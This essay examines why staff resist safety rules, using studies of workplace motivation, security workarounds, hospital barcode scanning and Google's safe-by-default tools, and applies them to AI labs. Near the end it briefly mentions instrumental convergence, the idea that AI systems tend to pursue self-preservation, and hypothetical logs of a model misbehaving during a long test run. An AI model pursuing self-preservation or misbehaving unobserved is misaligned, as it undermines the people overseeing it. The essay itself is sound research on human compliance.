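In most workplaces, managers give the reasons and apply the pressure. *Leader autonomy support in the workplace* (Slemp, Kern and colleagues, 2018) pooled 72 sources covering 32,870 people. Nearly all the data came from surveys of how supportive employees found their managers. After adjustment for measurement error, autonomy support correlated with autonomous motivation (.38) and job satisfaction (.56). Its average correlation with controlled motivation was zero.

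Employees with supportive managers reported better reasons for working, but on average they felt no less external pressure or guilt than other employees. Slemp and colleagues estimate that in 80% of settings the true correlation between support and these pressures lies between −.22 and .23, so support goes with less pressure in some workplaces and more in others. They suggest that a supportive manager might sometimes add to the internal pressure, because employees do not want to disappoint her.

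The correlation with job performance was .25 overall, but it depended on how performance was measured. In studies where employees rated their own performance, it was .35. The rest of the data, about half, came from supervisors, peers or objective measures, so the correlation there must have been about .15. That corresponds to about 2% of the variance in performance, compared with 12% for self-ratings. The lower figure is more relevant to a lab, but it is still indirect evidence, because the meta-analysis did not measure compliance with safety rules.

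### Why clinicians would obey a data law

Tovmasyan, Weinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy over authority*, studied compliance more directly. They invented a law that would require clinicians to share sensitive patient data so that developers could train diagnostic AI that works equally well for all groups of patients. The law set fairness against privacy, and many clinicians care about both. In three online studies, healthcare staff read about the law and rated possible reasons for following it. The autonomous reasons included "Because acting in line with it is consistent with who I am", while the controlled ones concerned punishment and reputation. Participants then rated their willingness to follow the law from 0 to 100.

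| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 133 | 150 | 237 |
| Correlation of autonomous reasons with willingness | .63 | .60 | .56 |
| Correlation of controlled reasons with willingness | .06 | .18 | .43 |

Autonomous reasons predicted greater willingness in every study. Controlled reasons did so inconsistently, but they never predicted lower willingness, which fits poorly with the view that fear of punishment drives out good motives. In the third study, people who gave more autonomous reasons also tended to give more controlled ones (r = .48), so many of them seem to have had both.

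In an experiment within the third study, Tovmasyan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to be told that a clinician who broke the law would receive a warning, pay a fine of $17,500 or lose their licence. They report that willingness to comply was about four points higher for each step up in severity. However, that result comes from a model that holds constant participants' reasons for following the law and their opinion of whether the penalty was appropriate, and the penalty probably changed both. If the threat of losing a licence frightens clinicians into complying but also convinces them that the law is unjust, a model that holds their sense of injustice constant will count only the first effect. A simple comparison of the randomised groups is a better guide, and it shows a correlation of only .04 between severity and willingness.

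Harsher penalties were also associated with slightly weaker autonomous reasons (r = −.14), as self-determination theory would predict. But penalties had the same correlation with how much participants valued inclusion, a general value that a hypothetical fine should hardly affect. The groups may have differed slightly by chance, so the result is suggestive at best.

The high correlations for autonomous reasons should also be discounted somewhat. One of the items was "Because I believe this law is fair, just, and legitimate", and agreeing with that is nearly the same as saying one would follow the law. Tovmasyan and colleagues concede that the item may partly measure how much people value fairness in general. They also note that people like to attribute their own obedience to principle and other people's to fear. The law in these studies was also fictional, so no participant could actually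 obey or break it.

Earlier research they cite suggests that a sense of choice may matter less where a rule is obviously legitimate. Among police officers and staff, feeling free to choose seemed less important for their intentions to reduce prejudice at work, presumably because they accepted that the organisation had a right to restrict prejudiced behaviour. The same might be true of rules on access to model weights, but probably not of a disputed test of model behaviour.

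### Does autonomy support cause any of this?

The largest body of workplace evidence cannot establish whether managers' support causes employees' motivation. Hagger and Star (2026), in *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, pooled 192 studies of 93,552 people. Most of the studies were correlational, and almost all of the outcomes were self-reported. When an employee rates her manager, motives and performance in a single questionnaire, a good mood can raise all three scores. Managers may also give more freedom to people who are already motivated, in which case the motivation causes the support.

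Hagger and Star used the pooled correlations to fit a model in which support from managers satisfies employees' needs, which leads to autonomous motivation and then to better outcomes. The results were consistent with the theory. Their statistics improve on those of Slemp and colleagues, who had tested a similar model but filled some gaps with correlations from an earlier meta-analysis. Neither model can establish the direction of cause, which the researchers took from the theory in advance. Hagger and Star present their results as a way to choose targets for later intervention studies.

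Studies that follow people over time give somewhat better evidence. Williams and Deci tracked medical students through a five-month course that taught them to consider patients' psychological and social circumstances as well as their biology. Students who found the teaching more supportive of their autonomy developed more autonomous reasons for learning. Those whose reasons became more autonomous also came to believe more strongly in the course's values, and this belief persisted two years later. Five months after the course, the students interviewed a simulated patient, and those who had finished the course with more autonomous reasons and a stronger belief in its values were rated as more patient-centred. This is encouraging for AI labs, because the students were becoming experts and the interview measured their behaviour. But nobody had randomly assigned them to supportive teachers, and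 students who already liked the approach may have found the teaching more supportive.

### An attempt to train managers

In *Self-Determination in a Work Organization*, Deci, Connell and Ryan (1989) worked with repair technicians and their managers at a large office-machine company, and tried to change how the managers behaved. At each of three branches, a consultant spent 13 days training managers to encourage initiative, give feedback without pressure and recognise how their staff felt. The branches received the training at different times so that the later ones could serve as a comparison for the first.

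Average scores for supporting autonomy rose from 51.5 to 63.5 among the eight trained managers in the first branch, while those of the 13 untrained managers fell from 56.5 to 54.0. The scores came from the managers' own answers about how they would handle imaginary problems. The trained managers had just spent weeks learning which answers were supportive, so their higher scores may not reflect a change in how they managed.

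It is much less clear that the technicians noticed. When the first training ended, only one of 16 measures of their attitudes had improved relative to the other branches. This may have been too early to see a change, since technicians were nearly always on the road and typically saw their manager briefly once a week. By the final survey, trust in the company had risen from 3.2 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, but by then every branch in the comparison had received the training. The company's own attitude survey did include two untrained branches. Satisfaction rose from 3.31 to 3.48 in the trained branches and fell from 3.65 to 3.44 in the untrained ones. Because the untrained branches started higher, some of this could be both groups drifting back towards the average.

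The company's circumstances also complicated the results. At the start, it had cut jobs and frozen pay, and managers' supportiveness was not significantly related to how their teams felt. A year later, after the freeze had ended, the correlation between managers' supportiveness and general job satisfaction was .69. With only 15 teams, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about .3 to .9, and the effects of the training can't be separated from those of the end of the freeze. Still, technicians who feared for their jobs may well have cared little about their manager's style.

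### What a field trial would need

A convincing trial at an AI lab would keep the safety rule and its enforcement the same for everyone and vary only how managers introduce it. If the rule were the one about documenting risky experiments, half of the teams, chosen at random, would have managers trained to explain the reason for the records, acknowledge the time they take and leave the format open. The other managers would need equally long training on something else, since attention from a consultant can improve morale. Randomising whole teams makes more sense than randomising individuals, because teammates share a manager and talk to each other. The comparison managers should not receive the first kind of training until the trial is over, which the office-machine company did not allow for.

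The main outcome should be how complete the records are. Assessors who don't know which teams had the training could compare a sample of records with the computer logs and count what the researchers left out. Surveys would be a useful separate measure of whether motives had changed. The most informative stage would come some months later, when the lab stops its routine checks of the records and, after a while, compares them with the logs again. Records should then get worse among staff whose motives are external, but not among staff who have internalized the rule. A lab would want to choose a rule for which a few months of worse records would do no harm.

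A trial would need to be large. A correlation of .15, like the one between autonomy support and performance that employees did not rate themselves, is equivalent to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between two equal groups. A trial that randomised individuals would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. If it randomised teams of eight whose members are slightly alike in how they keep records (an intraclass correlation of .05), it would need about 470 people, or roughly 60 teams, so several labs might have to run it together.

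## Resistance as a response to cost: workarounds, and rules built into tools

A researcher can agree with a safety rule, not resent it, and still skip it to meet a deadline. Neither reactance theory nor self-determination theory explains this behavior very well. The computer scientist Angela Sasse, who has studied why office workers break security rules, and her colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Rules take time from the work that employers judge people on, so people work around the rules that take too much time.

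### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits they saw in complying, both for themselves and for the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people have a limited "compliance budget" of effort they will spend on rules that don't serve their main task. They argued that companies should manage it like any financial budget.

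In its simplest form, the idea is that a person keeps complying as long as

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

where each c is the cost to her of one demand, minus any benefit she sees in it, and B is her budget. Because the costs add up, she may skip a two-minute rule that she considers sensible if other rules have already used up her patience.

Suppose a researcher runs 12 experiments a week and her lab wants a 15-minute safety form for each, or 180 minutes in all. She sees no benefit to herself in the forms and will spend only 120 minutes a week on compliance. She can complete eight forms properly and neglect four, or spend ten minutes on each of the 12, which is closer to tick-box compliance. If the lab then adds an hour of compulsory security training every week, she has time for only four proper forms, even though the forms haven't changed.

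Which forms she neglects also matters. Suppose nine of the experiments are routine and need ten minutes of paperwork each, while the other three are risky and need 30. The total is still 180 minutes. If she does the quick forms first, they take 90 minutes and leave enough time for one of the risky experiments' forms. She completes ten forms instead of eight, but the two she skips are both for risky experiments. A lab that tracked only the completion rate would think compliance had improved.

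Nobody can observe a person's budget, B, directly, so the theory can explain any outcome after the fact by saying that she had some budget left or had run out. But it does make predictions that could fail, such as that adding a demanding rule should worsen compliance with unrelated rules. Reactance theory, with its idea of a reactive spiral, might predict that too. The two theories differ more clearly when a lab makes a form quicker to fill in but keeps it compulsory. That should help if the problem is cost, and do little if the problem is lost freedom. Seventeen interviews cannot settle this, but a lab could learn something from the records it already keeps.

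### Shadow security

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews with staff at a large multinational company. All 118 employees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. Many broke the official rules and took their own precautions instead, a practice Kirlappos and colleagues call shadow security.

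| Obstacle | What staff did instead | Interviewees who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with the secure network connection | Kept working copies of files on their laptops | 12 |
| Long waits for access to a system | Used a colleague's account | 13 |
| Too many passwords to remember | Wrote them down and tried to protect the list | 37 |
| Security measures that blocked their work | Used other unapproved methods, such as having senders disguise a file's type | 43 |

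One interviewee described a new team member who received his own access after about four months, when he was about to leave. Until then, he used other people's logins.

*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), a study of an energy company, found that employees thought their workarounds were reasonably secure because they had added a precaution. Someone who moved files on an unencrypted memory stick would delete them from the stick afterwards, not realising that deleted files are often easy to recover. Others assumed that a Windows password protected the files on a lost laptop. Staff also reasoned that they had used these workarounds many times and nothing bad had happened.

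An employee who has often taken a shortcut without seeing a leak has very little evidence that it is safe. If the shortcut has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a leak each time, someone who takes it 200 times has an 82% chance of never seeing one. But if 1,000 employees each take it 200 times, the company should expect about 200 leaks.

Some employees knew their workarounds were risky. In a survey for the 2013 study, 1,256 staff read about a team that needed to share restricted files before a deadline, when setting up access would take about a week. The most popular solution, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the whole archive to everyone on the team's mailing list. The people who chose it rated it the second riskiest option. In their comments, most respondents treated the harm from missing the deadline as certain and severe, and the harm from breaking the policy as only possible.

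The managers responsible for the rules mostly did not see the workarounds. They had no good channel for hearing about problems, and it is easy to mistake a lack of complaints for proof that a rule works. Eight interviewees in the shadow security study felt that the concerns staff raised went unnoticed. Line managers, by contrast, often knew about the workarounds and went along with them because they valued productivity more. They also decided who could see what and advised their teams on security, yet the three managers interviewed said they had received no security training.

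Formal threats did not help much. One of the researchers had studied a company where breaking any of the principal security rules was grounds for instant dismissal. Kirlappos and colleagues write that enforcing this would have meant dismissing half of the workforce every month.

The interviewees behind this evidence volunteered through a company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. The 2013 and 2014 papers also appear to draw on largely the same interviews, which makes them closer to one study than two. Their numbers are not reliable as rates. The earlier paper reports that half of employees shared passwords to give colleagues quick access, whereas the later paper's count of borrowed accounts includes only 13 people. Lack of time is also a more respectable excuse than disliking being told what to do, so interviews may exaggerate the role of cost.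 *"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization* (2015), a follow-up in another organisation, identified more workarounds of this kind.

The 2013 study sorted the reasons for breaking rules in these interviews into three groups: complying took too much time or effort, staff did not see the point, or they could not comply at all. For example, some employees had encrypted memory sticks that were too small for their files, so they could not comply however willing they were or however much time they had.

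### Barcodes in hospitals

Researchers have observed workarounds directly in hospitals. Many hospitals require nurses to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine, so that a computer can check the patient, drug, dose, route and time. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed computer logs, and found 15 types of workaround.

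In seven of the types, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, they did steps in the wrong order, typically recording a medicine as given before the patient had swallowed it. In the remaining seven, they changed or added a step. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, clipboards or the scanner itself, or wore several patients' barcodes on their sleeves. The computer then recorded a correct scan, even though nobody had checked who was in the bed.

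Koppel and colleagues identified 31 probable causes of the workarounds. Batteries died, wireless connections dropped, and computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some medicine barcodes were covered by labels reminding nurses to scan them. Slow or difficult scanning contributed to 14 of the 15 types of workaround, which fits well with the explanation that people resist rules that take time and effort. But some nurses believed they were protecting patients when they muted alarms or skipped a scan to let someone sleep, and none of the workarounds was malicious.

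It is harder to say how often the workarounds happened. In one month of logs from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded and 4.2% of the patients. Koppel and colleagues caution that these figures do not measure the frequency of workarounds. They could be too high, because a nurse has to use the override when a barcode is torn, or too low, because scanning a copy of a barcode posted on a doorframe does not require an override. For more than three-quarters of the medicine overrides, the recorded reason was that the barcode would not scan, which does not show whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault.

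Direct observation suggests that workarounds can be much more common than overrides. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* reports at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 medication administrations, based on disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals from 2014 to 2016. The hospitals, systems and definitions differed from those in the American study, so the gap between 62.7% and 10.3% doesn't measure what the American logs missed. Still, a lab that counts only official exceptions will probably undercount workarounds.

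The problem has persisted beyond the early equipment. A 2025 review of qualitative studies, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, found that poor fit with clinical work could still easily undermine the benefits of scanning.

### Making the safe way the default

If people break rules because following them takes too much time or effort, the obvious remedy is to make the safe way easier than the unsafe one. Koppel and colleagues recommend that, with rare exceptions, following a policy should be easier than working around it. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) draws the same conclusion from the compliance budget. People are much more likely to act securely when security is the default and acting insecurely takes more time or effort.

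Google has taken this approach with two common flaws in web software. One is SQL injection. Websites often insert text from visitors into database commands, and an attacker can type something that the database runs as part of the command. The traditional rule is that programmers must handle such text carefully every time, in what may be hundreds of places. The Google paper *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* argues that even experienced programmers who understand the danger will sometimes make mistakes.

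Google therefore changed the function that sends commands to one of its main databases. The function now accepts only a special type instead of ordinary text. Programmers can build this type from trusted sources, such as text written into the program itself, but they have to pass a visitor's words separately, as data. If a programmer forgets, the program fails an automatic check and does not run. Programmers need no extra vigilance to follow the rule, so it uses almost none of their compliance budget.

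Google treats cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets malicious code to run in another user's browser, in much the same way. A large application such as Gmail used to have tens of these flaws a year. After Google built protections into its standard frameworks, the yearly total across all the applications using them fell to the low single digits. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes both kinds of flaw as nearly eliminated at Google. The figures are Google's own, and other things also changed in the decade between the two periods they compare. But the drop is large enough that the new tools very probably caused much of it.

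More detailed numbers are available for Android, Google's operating system for phones. Programmers using the older languages C and C++ must take care not to write code that accidentally reads or overwrites the wrong part of memory, which attackers can exploit. In Rust, a newer language, the compiler rejects most code that could make such a mistake. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 about five years later. By November 2025, they made up less than 20% of all Android's flaws for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

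Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. At that rate, Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust would contain about 5,000. Google had found one in the Rust code and fixed it before release. Chance is unlikely to explain much of the difference, even though an estimate based on a single flaw is imprecise. A stronger objection is that people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code.

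The safe language, Rust, also saved time. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google reversed medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Many engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but Google did not assign projects to languages at random, so teams may have chosen Rust for work that suited it.

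Built-in protection also covers only the dangers its designers had in mind. Rust will not stop a programmer from giving the wrong app permission to read someone's messages. Android's November 2026 updates still fixed more than 200 flaws of all kinds, including a critical one that let attackers run code without the user doing anything (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

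A larger limitation of this evidence is that Google's programmers were mostly trying to write safe code and making mistakes. The evidence shows that a built-in rule can work far better than asking people to be careful, but it doesn't show what happens when a skilled person wants to get past the rule. A default can also burden someone other than the user. For example, automated monitoring takes computing power that a lab could otherwise use for research.

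### Exceptions that become habits

Any useful system has to allow some exceptions. Operating systems have to communicate directly with hardware, which Rust's checks do not fully allow for, so programmers can mark a section of code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in such sections. Google's web frameworks also have exceptions, including older components that engineers have not yet rewritten.

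In hospitals, an exception can become routine. Over one year, the barcode systems at the four hospitals with override logs issued 23,828 warnings that apparently led a nurse to change what she was doing, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans. In the month covered by the logs, there were about 84 overrides per 1,000. The periods differ, but that is roughly 20 overrides for every error caught. A nurse who has often overridden the system because of a smudged label may reasonably expect the next problem to be another smudged label. Koppel and colleagues note that some workarounds may even have become accepted as "best practices", in which case their study would not have counted them.

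Google makes exceptions harder to get by requiring programmers to label the exempt code and an expert to review it before it goes into use. Google told the US standards agency NIST that such exceptions were very infrequent. The review works partly because the ordinary, safe way is good enough for nearly everything, so programmers request few exceptions. If half of all projects needed one, the reviewers would either delay the work or start approving requests without reading them.

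A lab could therefore make exceptions too easy or too hard to get. Staff will use a one-click exception whenever the tool annoys them, but if an exception takes a week, they will borrow a colleague's access, as the energy company's employees did. A reasonable compromise is to grant urgent exceptions quickly, have them expire automatically, and review them afterwards. Frequent requests for the same exception are also evidence that the default does not fit the work.

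A second safeguard helps when an exception goes wrong. The one memory-safety flaw that Google found in Android's Rust code would not have been exploitable, because a separate system for allocating memory blocked it. But the crash reports were unclear about the cause, which slowed the investigation until Google improved them.

### Who maintains the tools

Building a rule into a tool changes whom the company has to trust. At Google, a small team of security engineers maintains the safe web libraries for many thousands of developers. Kern explains that experts still have to reason carefully about the risky operations, but only inside a few small modules. Everyone else can use those modules without knowing what could go wrong.

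This trade-off is worthwhile for most companies, since checking the work of a small team is easier than checking the work of thousands of people. However, a mistake in a shared module can affect everything built on it. The maintainers also have deadlines and compliance budgets, and they may be able to change or switch off a rule that nobody else can avoid. It helps to require a second person to approve such changes and to keep a record that the maintainers cannot edit, although these safeguards are also procedures that somebody has to follow.

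Building rules into tools may be harder for AI labs than for hospitals. A nurse who dislikes the scanner usually cannot rewrite its software, but some of the engineers who find a lab's rules inconvenient may also maintain the systems that enforce them. Making a rule the default is not enough for this small group, who also need to accept the reason for it.

### Procedures that need judgement

A computer can enforce a rule if it can check the relevant condition when someone acts. Most of a lab's isolation, access and logging rules can be enforced this way, and a computer can also run the standard capability tests.

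Other parts of a lab's safety work are different:

- Deciding whether the tests resemble the way people will really use the model.
- Working out whether an odd result is a harmless glitch or a warning.
- Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and who should bear it.
- Deciding whether an exception is justified.
- Recognising that something has gone wrong badly enough to report.

Software can require evidence that someone has done these things, but it cannot make them think. Some hospitals required a second nurse to confirm high-risk medicines, and Koppel and colleagues found that the second nurse sometimes confirmed without reviewing them. The record then showed two approvals when at most one nurse had checked the medicine. Incident reports can fail in a similar way. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, includes a study in which nurses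 avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error.

Automation can also weaken the judgement it is supposed to support. Some nurses relied on the scanner to catch mistakes and stopped reading medicine labels. A researcher whose model has passed every automatic test might likewise feel less need to read through what it did, even though the tests may have missed the behaviour that matters.

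Automation can take over the clerical part of a procedure like this. Suppose the researcher spends ten of the 15 minutes on her safety form copying settings that the lab's computers already hold, and the other five considering what could go wrong. If software fills in the settings, her 12 forms take 60 minutes a week instead of 180, which is within her budget of 120. The lab could save another hour by having a model write the risk assessment, but then the form would give her no reason to think about the experiment.

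## Resistance as expert judgement: doubts about the rule and about who wrote it

A researcher with plenty of time for a safety form may still leave it blank because she thinks its questions are the wrong ones. Theories that attribute resistance to lost freedom, weak motivation or the burden of complying don't account for the possibility that she is right.

### When the expert knows better

People write rules in advance for a whole class of cases, but a researcher deals with a particular case later, when she may know things that nobody knew when the rule was written. Suppose a lab bans internet access during tests, and she wants to test whether a model can recognise newly created scam websites. If she follows the rule, she has to use old pages that the model may have seen in training, and the lab could release the model with false confidence. Breaking the rule might make the public safer,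 and she may well understand the model better than the person who wrote the ban.

People do break rules for their employer's benefit. The psychologist Jason Dahling and his colleagues study "pro-social rule breaking", a term from earlier work by Morrison, which includes breaking a rule to work more efficiently or to help a colleague. Good intentions don't make the judgement correct, and even if the researcher is right about the test, she could ask for an exception instead of breaking the rule. If a lab lets experts ignore a rule whenever they feel confident, the rule will restrain only those who already have doubts.

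### Three objections that need different answers

Suppose a lab requires a second researcher to approve any test that runs a model for more than a day, and three staff members object.

One of them points out that the second researcher approves everything without reading it, so the rule does not reduce the risk. She needs evidence that the approvals catch mistakes, or a better procedure. The lab could slip some flawed test plans into the queue and count how many the approvers notice.

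Her colleague thinks the risk is not real, because a model this weak could do no harm in a week. He would object just as much to a better approval procedure. He needs evidence about the hazard, such as logs of a similar model misbehaving during a long run. If he still disagrees, the lab has to decide without his agreement and should tell him so.

The last objector might accept the same rule if someone else had written it. She complains that the policy team has never trained a model and did not consult anyone who has. More evidence from that team may not help, because she doubts the team is competent to choose it. She needs to know who wrote the rule, what they knew and how she can challenge it.

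In practice, people combine these objections, and someone who simply resents the policy team may find it more respectable to criticise the procedure. But the difference shows up among AI researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits. Twenty identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Yet the group was split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments when a model crosses them. One objection was that a precise limit, such as a test score, is easier to apply but matches the real danger less well. Almost all the researchers favoured transparency measures, so many of the critics seem to have accepted the risk but doubted that red lines were the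 right rule.

### Why doctors don't follow guidelines

Medicine has much more evidence on experts who depart from official advice. *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) reviewed 76 articles, which included 120 surveys of doctors, and sorted the barriers to following guidelines into seven types.

| Barrier | What it concerns | Surveys | Doctors reporting it |
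|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware that the guideline exists | Knowledge | 46 | 1–84%, median 54.5% |
| Unfamiliar with its content | Knowledge | 31 | 0–89%, median 56.5% |
| Disagree with the guideline | Attitude | 33 | 1–91% |
| Doubt their ability to carry it out | Attitude | 19 | 1–65%, median 13% |
| Doubt that it will achieve its purpose | Attitude | 8 | 8–90%, median 26% |
| Habit or lack of motivation | Attitude | 14 | 23–66%, median 42% |
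| Lack of time or staff, patients' wishes, an awkward guideline | Circumstances | 34 | Varied by obstacle |

Resistance counts as expert judgement here only when researchers disagree with a guideline or doubt that it works. Much of what looks like resistance may be ignorance. At a lab that often revises its policies, some researchers who break a new rule may not have read it.

Doctors objected more to guidelines in general than to specific ones. At least 10% disagreed in 41 of 43 questions about guidelines in general, often because they found them oversimplified or a threat to their autonomy. The same was true of 29 of 47 questions about specific guidelines. Doctors also seemed to distrust the authors more when asked about guidelines in general. In one such survey, 85% doubted the authors' credibility, but fewer than 10% cited the authors' credibility or bias in any of the three questions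 about specific guidelines. Three questions are limited evidence, but an AI researcher who calls the safety process bureaucratic may still accept most of its rules, and a lab would learn more by asking her about each one.

The review cannot establish which barrier matters most. Of the 120 surveys, 70 examined only one type of barrier, so a survey about disagreement would have missed doctors who had never heard of the guideline. The doctors also reported their own reasons, which may not have been the real obstacles.

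### Fair procedures and trust in authority

The objection that a rule's author has no standing is partly about legitimacy, meaning whether employees think the people in charge are entitled to make the rules. It is also about procedural fairness, which depends on how those people make and apply decisions, including whether they hear objections and treat everyone alike.

The psychologists Tom Tyler and Steven Blader compared two ways of getting employees to follow rules. Under "command and control", employees respond to outside pressure such as surveillance and punishment. Under "self-regulation", employees follow rules because they want to, which they were predicted to do when they saw the authorities as legitimate and the rules as consistent with their own values. Tyler and Blader (2005) found in both of their studies that self-regulation had more influence than command and control. The outcomes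 they measured included rule breaking and adherence to company policy, according to the Institute for PR's *Employee Rule Adherence*. In related work, Tyler found that procedural fairness was the main influence on the ethical judgements behind employees' willingness to follow rules.

These results suggest that a researcher could lose an argument about a safety rule and still follow the rule, provided she thought the hearing was fair. Sanctions had less influence, but the results don't show that they are useless. Tyler and Blader also compared employees without changing how anyone managed them. Employees who follow the rules may get better treatment from their managers, or may think better of those managers, and either would produce the same association.

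Trust can also hide a bad rule. If researchers trust their safety team enough to accept without argument that long tests need approval, the team may never learn that the approvals catch no problems.

### The NeurIPS impact statement

In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS began requiring every submitted paper to include a statement about the work's possible effects on society, both good and bad. The rule applied to thousands of AI researchers. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

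Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted papers, for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. Most of the 37 spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and more than three-quarters believed that it played no part in the decision on their paper. Some called the requirement a "bureaucratic constraint", and one respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued being made to think about the effects of their work. The sample was small and respondents volunteered through online channels, so the survey is more reliable for the range of reactions than for how common each was.

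Many respondents doubted their own qualifications to predict social effects rather than the organisers' standing. Cabana and colleagues would class this as doubt about one's ability to carry out a guideline. Arguing for the importance of ethics would not have helped these researchers much. When asked what would have helped, 92% chose examples of good statements.

The statements were mostly short. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 accepted papers and found a mean length of 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for instance by stating "Not applicable". The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications, which makes sense if theorists saw no plausible risk to discuss. NeurIPS had told researchers they could opt out if their work was very theoretical, so it is perhaps more surprising that three-quarters of the theory papers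 did not. The statements also used more positive words than negative ones, though a word count is a crude measure of candour.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory impact statement after a year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The new checklist asked about limitations, reproducibility and possible harms, and let authors choose whether and where to discuss the harms. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found that only 32.9% of the 2021 papers discussed social impact. Of the 231 discussions they sampled, 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm and 2% put one into practice.

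The share of authors who wrote something fell from 90% to a third when they no longer had to, probably partly because most had never internalized the requirement. But the organisers had also changed the request to focus on harms and started counting the discussion towards the page limit, although they extended the limit by a page. Liu and colleagues also searched for set phrases such as "societal impact", so they may have missed some discussions.

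The NeurIPS handbook (2026) still requires the checklist and still makes a separate section on broader impacts optional. NeurIPS now also has a code of ethics and can revoke a paper's publication for violations. A short answer on the checklist can be reasonable. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a theory paper, says its authors knew of no direct path from their result to a specific social effect. *Tool-Genesis* (2026) is a clearer case of tick-box compliance. Its impact section contains a conference template's instructions, including a stock sentence that authors may copy word for word, and organisers who supply such a sentence can hardly blame authors for using it.

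### How far AI researchers disagree about severe risk

The same evidence will not answer every researcher who thinks a risk is not real, because their estimates differ so much. In 2023, the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered one version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean.

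The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts varied the wording of many questions to check for framing effects, but that would not fully answer an objection to the choice of topic.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking researchers in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The other 97% did not necessarily dismiss existential risk, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about harms she can already see. About three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities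 or research organisations, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion inside frontier labs.

Labs and universities seem to differ. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that they regularly discussed AI systems improving themselves and that their leaders encouraged it, while academics described a culture of scepticism. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces this scepticism to earlier periods when inflated promises damaged the field's reputation. Lab researchers may worry more because they have watched progress closely, but people who already believed in rapid progress may also be more likely to join a lab. The interviews cannot separate these explanations. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

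Some researchers with lab experience think the risk of human extinction from AI is very high. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's estimate as more than 10% within a decade, and that of Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as about 50% with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These estimates rest on assumptions that differ too much for them to be averaged, and people who speak publicly are unlikely to be typical.

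A lab does not necessarily need its researchers to agree on how probable a catastrophe is. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Of these, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

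Field also found that 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−.23). Field suggests that unfamiliarity may cause some of the scepticism. The scepticism could also come first, since people who dismiss a risk have little reason to read about it. Giving participants a short reading barely changed their views, so a compulsory article is unlikely to change much in a lab.

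### Harms that experts have never seen

Even a very good researcher may be a poor judge of rare harms, because she gets almost no feedback on them. She soon notices if a sandbox breaks her code but may never learn that it prevented a disaster.

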